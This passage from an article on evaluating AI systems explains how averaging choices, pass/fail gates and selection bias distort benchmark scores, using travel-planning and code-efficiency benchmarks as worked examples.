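The relaxed plan ranks first under the plain average because two-thirds of the rules concern comfort. With family averaging, designers can add detailed comfort rules without giving comfort more weight. But the single budget rule then counts as much as all eight comfort rules together, and a traveller who needs frequent rest might prefer the plain average's ranking. The choice of average probably affects the published scores too. Gemini's overall preference score was 0.64, and its weakest family was comfort and pace, at 0.39. That family has the most rules, so a plain average would probably lower the overall score.

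Rules that don't apply are left out of the score. If this traveller has no transport preferences, the other three families each count for a third instead of a quarter. The rushed plan falls from 0.81 to 0.75 and the relaxed plan rises from 0.25 to 0.33, though neither plan has changed. Counting the missing family as zero would be worse, because the rushed plan would drop to 0.56 for not meeting preferences that the traveller doesn't have.

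The request, not the plan, should determine which rules apply. Otherwise a system could raise its score by leaving out details needed to check a rule. TREK follows this principle by treating a sight without a readable visiting time as a violation.

### Comparing quality among outputs that pass

In Trip+, Qwen3.5-122B chose the right type of response 34% of the time, and Gemma-4-31B 90%. Their overall plan scores are almost equal, at 0.639 and 0.643, because these scores cover only plans that passed the gate. As with TripScore, the model that passes less often may have been graded mostly on easy requests.

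This can even reverse a ranking. Suppose two systems each attempt 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks passed | 90 | 80 |
| Quality on those | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Hard tasks passed | 60 | 10 |
| Quality on those | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Quality on all tasks passed | 0.68 | 0.72 |

System A is better at everything, but its average quality score is lower because the average includes only passed tasks, and System A passes more of the hard ones. *Evaluating Language Models for Efficient Code Generation* (2024) notes the same problem in measuring program speed, where each model's correctness affects which tasks count toward its average.

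The usual remedy is to compare two systems only on tasks that both passed. If A passed all 90 of the tasks that B passed, with the same quality at each level of difficulty, A would lead by 0.77 to 0.72 on those tasks.

Gong, Yu and colleagues (2026) used this remedy in *DSEffi-Bench*, which has 1,000 data-science programming tasks. Kimi-K2.5 solved 40.2% of them and GPT-5.4 solved 66.9%, but Kimi's correct programs had the higher speed score, at 73.6% compared with 71.7%. Kimi still led, by 76.7% to 73.5%, on the 131 tasks that all six models in a smaller comparison had solved. Gong and colleagues conclude that differences in which tasks the models solved do not explain Kimi's lead.

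The comparison is convincing for the 131 shared tasks, but they are only 13% of the benchmark. All six models also had higher speed scores on them than on all the tasks each had solved, which suggests that the shared tasks are easier. The comparison can't show which model writes faster code for difficult problems.

Comparing systems only on problems they all passed creates its own selection problem, which gets worse with each weak system in the comparison. *On Evaluating the Efficiency of Source Code Generated by LLMs* (2024) compared running times this way, which left no comparison on the hard problems. On the medium ones, it compared only GPT-4 and DeepSeek Coder, which had 12 solved problems in common.

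Designers can sometimes avoid selection bias by scoring failures as well as successes. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) rated how methodically coding agents worked. GPT-4o had the lowest pass rate of eight models but ranked third for the quality of its successful runs. It also ranked third on the 22 tasks that all eight models had solved, and when the ratings included its failed runs. Scoring failures works only for qualities that are still worth measuring when the task fails. An agent can work methodically and still write a faulty patch, but an itinerary's appeal matters little if the hotel doesn't exist.

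### Near misses

All-or-nothing scoring also gives a nearly correct output the same score as a useless one. Sahoo and colleagues classed 54.9% of failed runs as partial failures because those runs stayed fairly close to approaches that had worked. They suggest that roughly half of all failures are recoverable, but they inferred this from the agents' steps, not from attempts to repair the patches.

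In TREK, DeepSeek produces a perfect plan only 4.9% of the time, but the separate checks show that it is much weaker at scheduling than at some other parts of planning. It leaves too little travel time on 85.4% of the requests where that check applies, but goes over budget on only 8.6% and includes invented details on only 5.4%. A developer might fix many of these plans with a scheduling tool. Nova-Pro produces no perfect plans. It also fails on travel time 89.5% of the time, but it omits explicitly requested or basic parts of the trip on 78.2% of requests, so better scheduling would fix far fewer of its plans.

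### What a benchmark report should contain

Readers need the pass rate for each gate and for all gates together, and the quality of the outputs that pass. Preferably, the report should compare quality on shared tasks and give the number of those tasks. If there is a combined score, the report should also give the score for a failure, the weights, and any floor or threshold.

Gong and colleagues publish the pass rate, the average quality of passing programs, and a combined score in which failures count as zero. The combined score is the product of the first two, so GPT-5.4, with a pass rate of 0.669 and a quality of 0.717, gets 0.48, and Kimi, with 0.402 and 0.736, gets 0.30. Their quality scale also gives zero to the slowest correct program for each task, so that program counts the same as a failure in the combined score.

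Publishing pass rates and quality separately lets readers try other scores for a failed program. The two models would tie only if a failed program scored 0.69, almost as much as an average correct one, so GPT-5.4's lead does not depend on the exact penalty. But on TripScore's free-form requests, the format penalty determines whether GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first.
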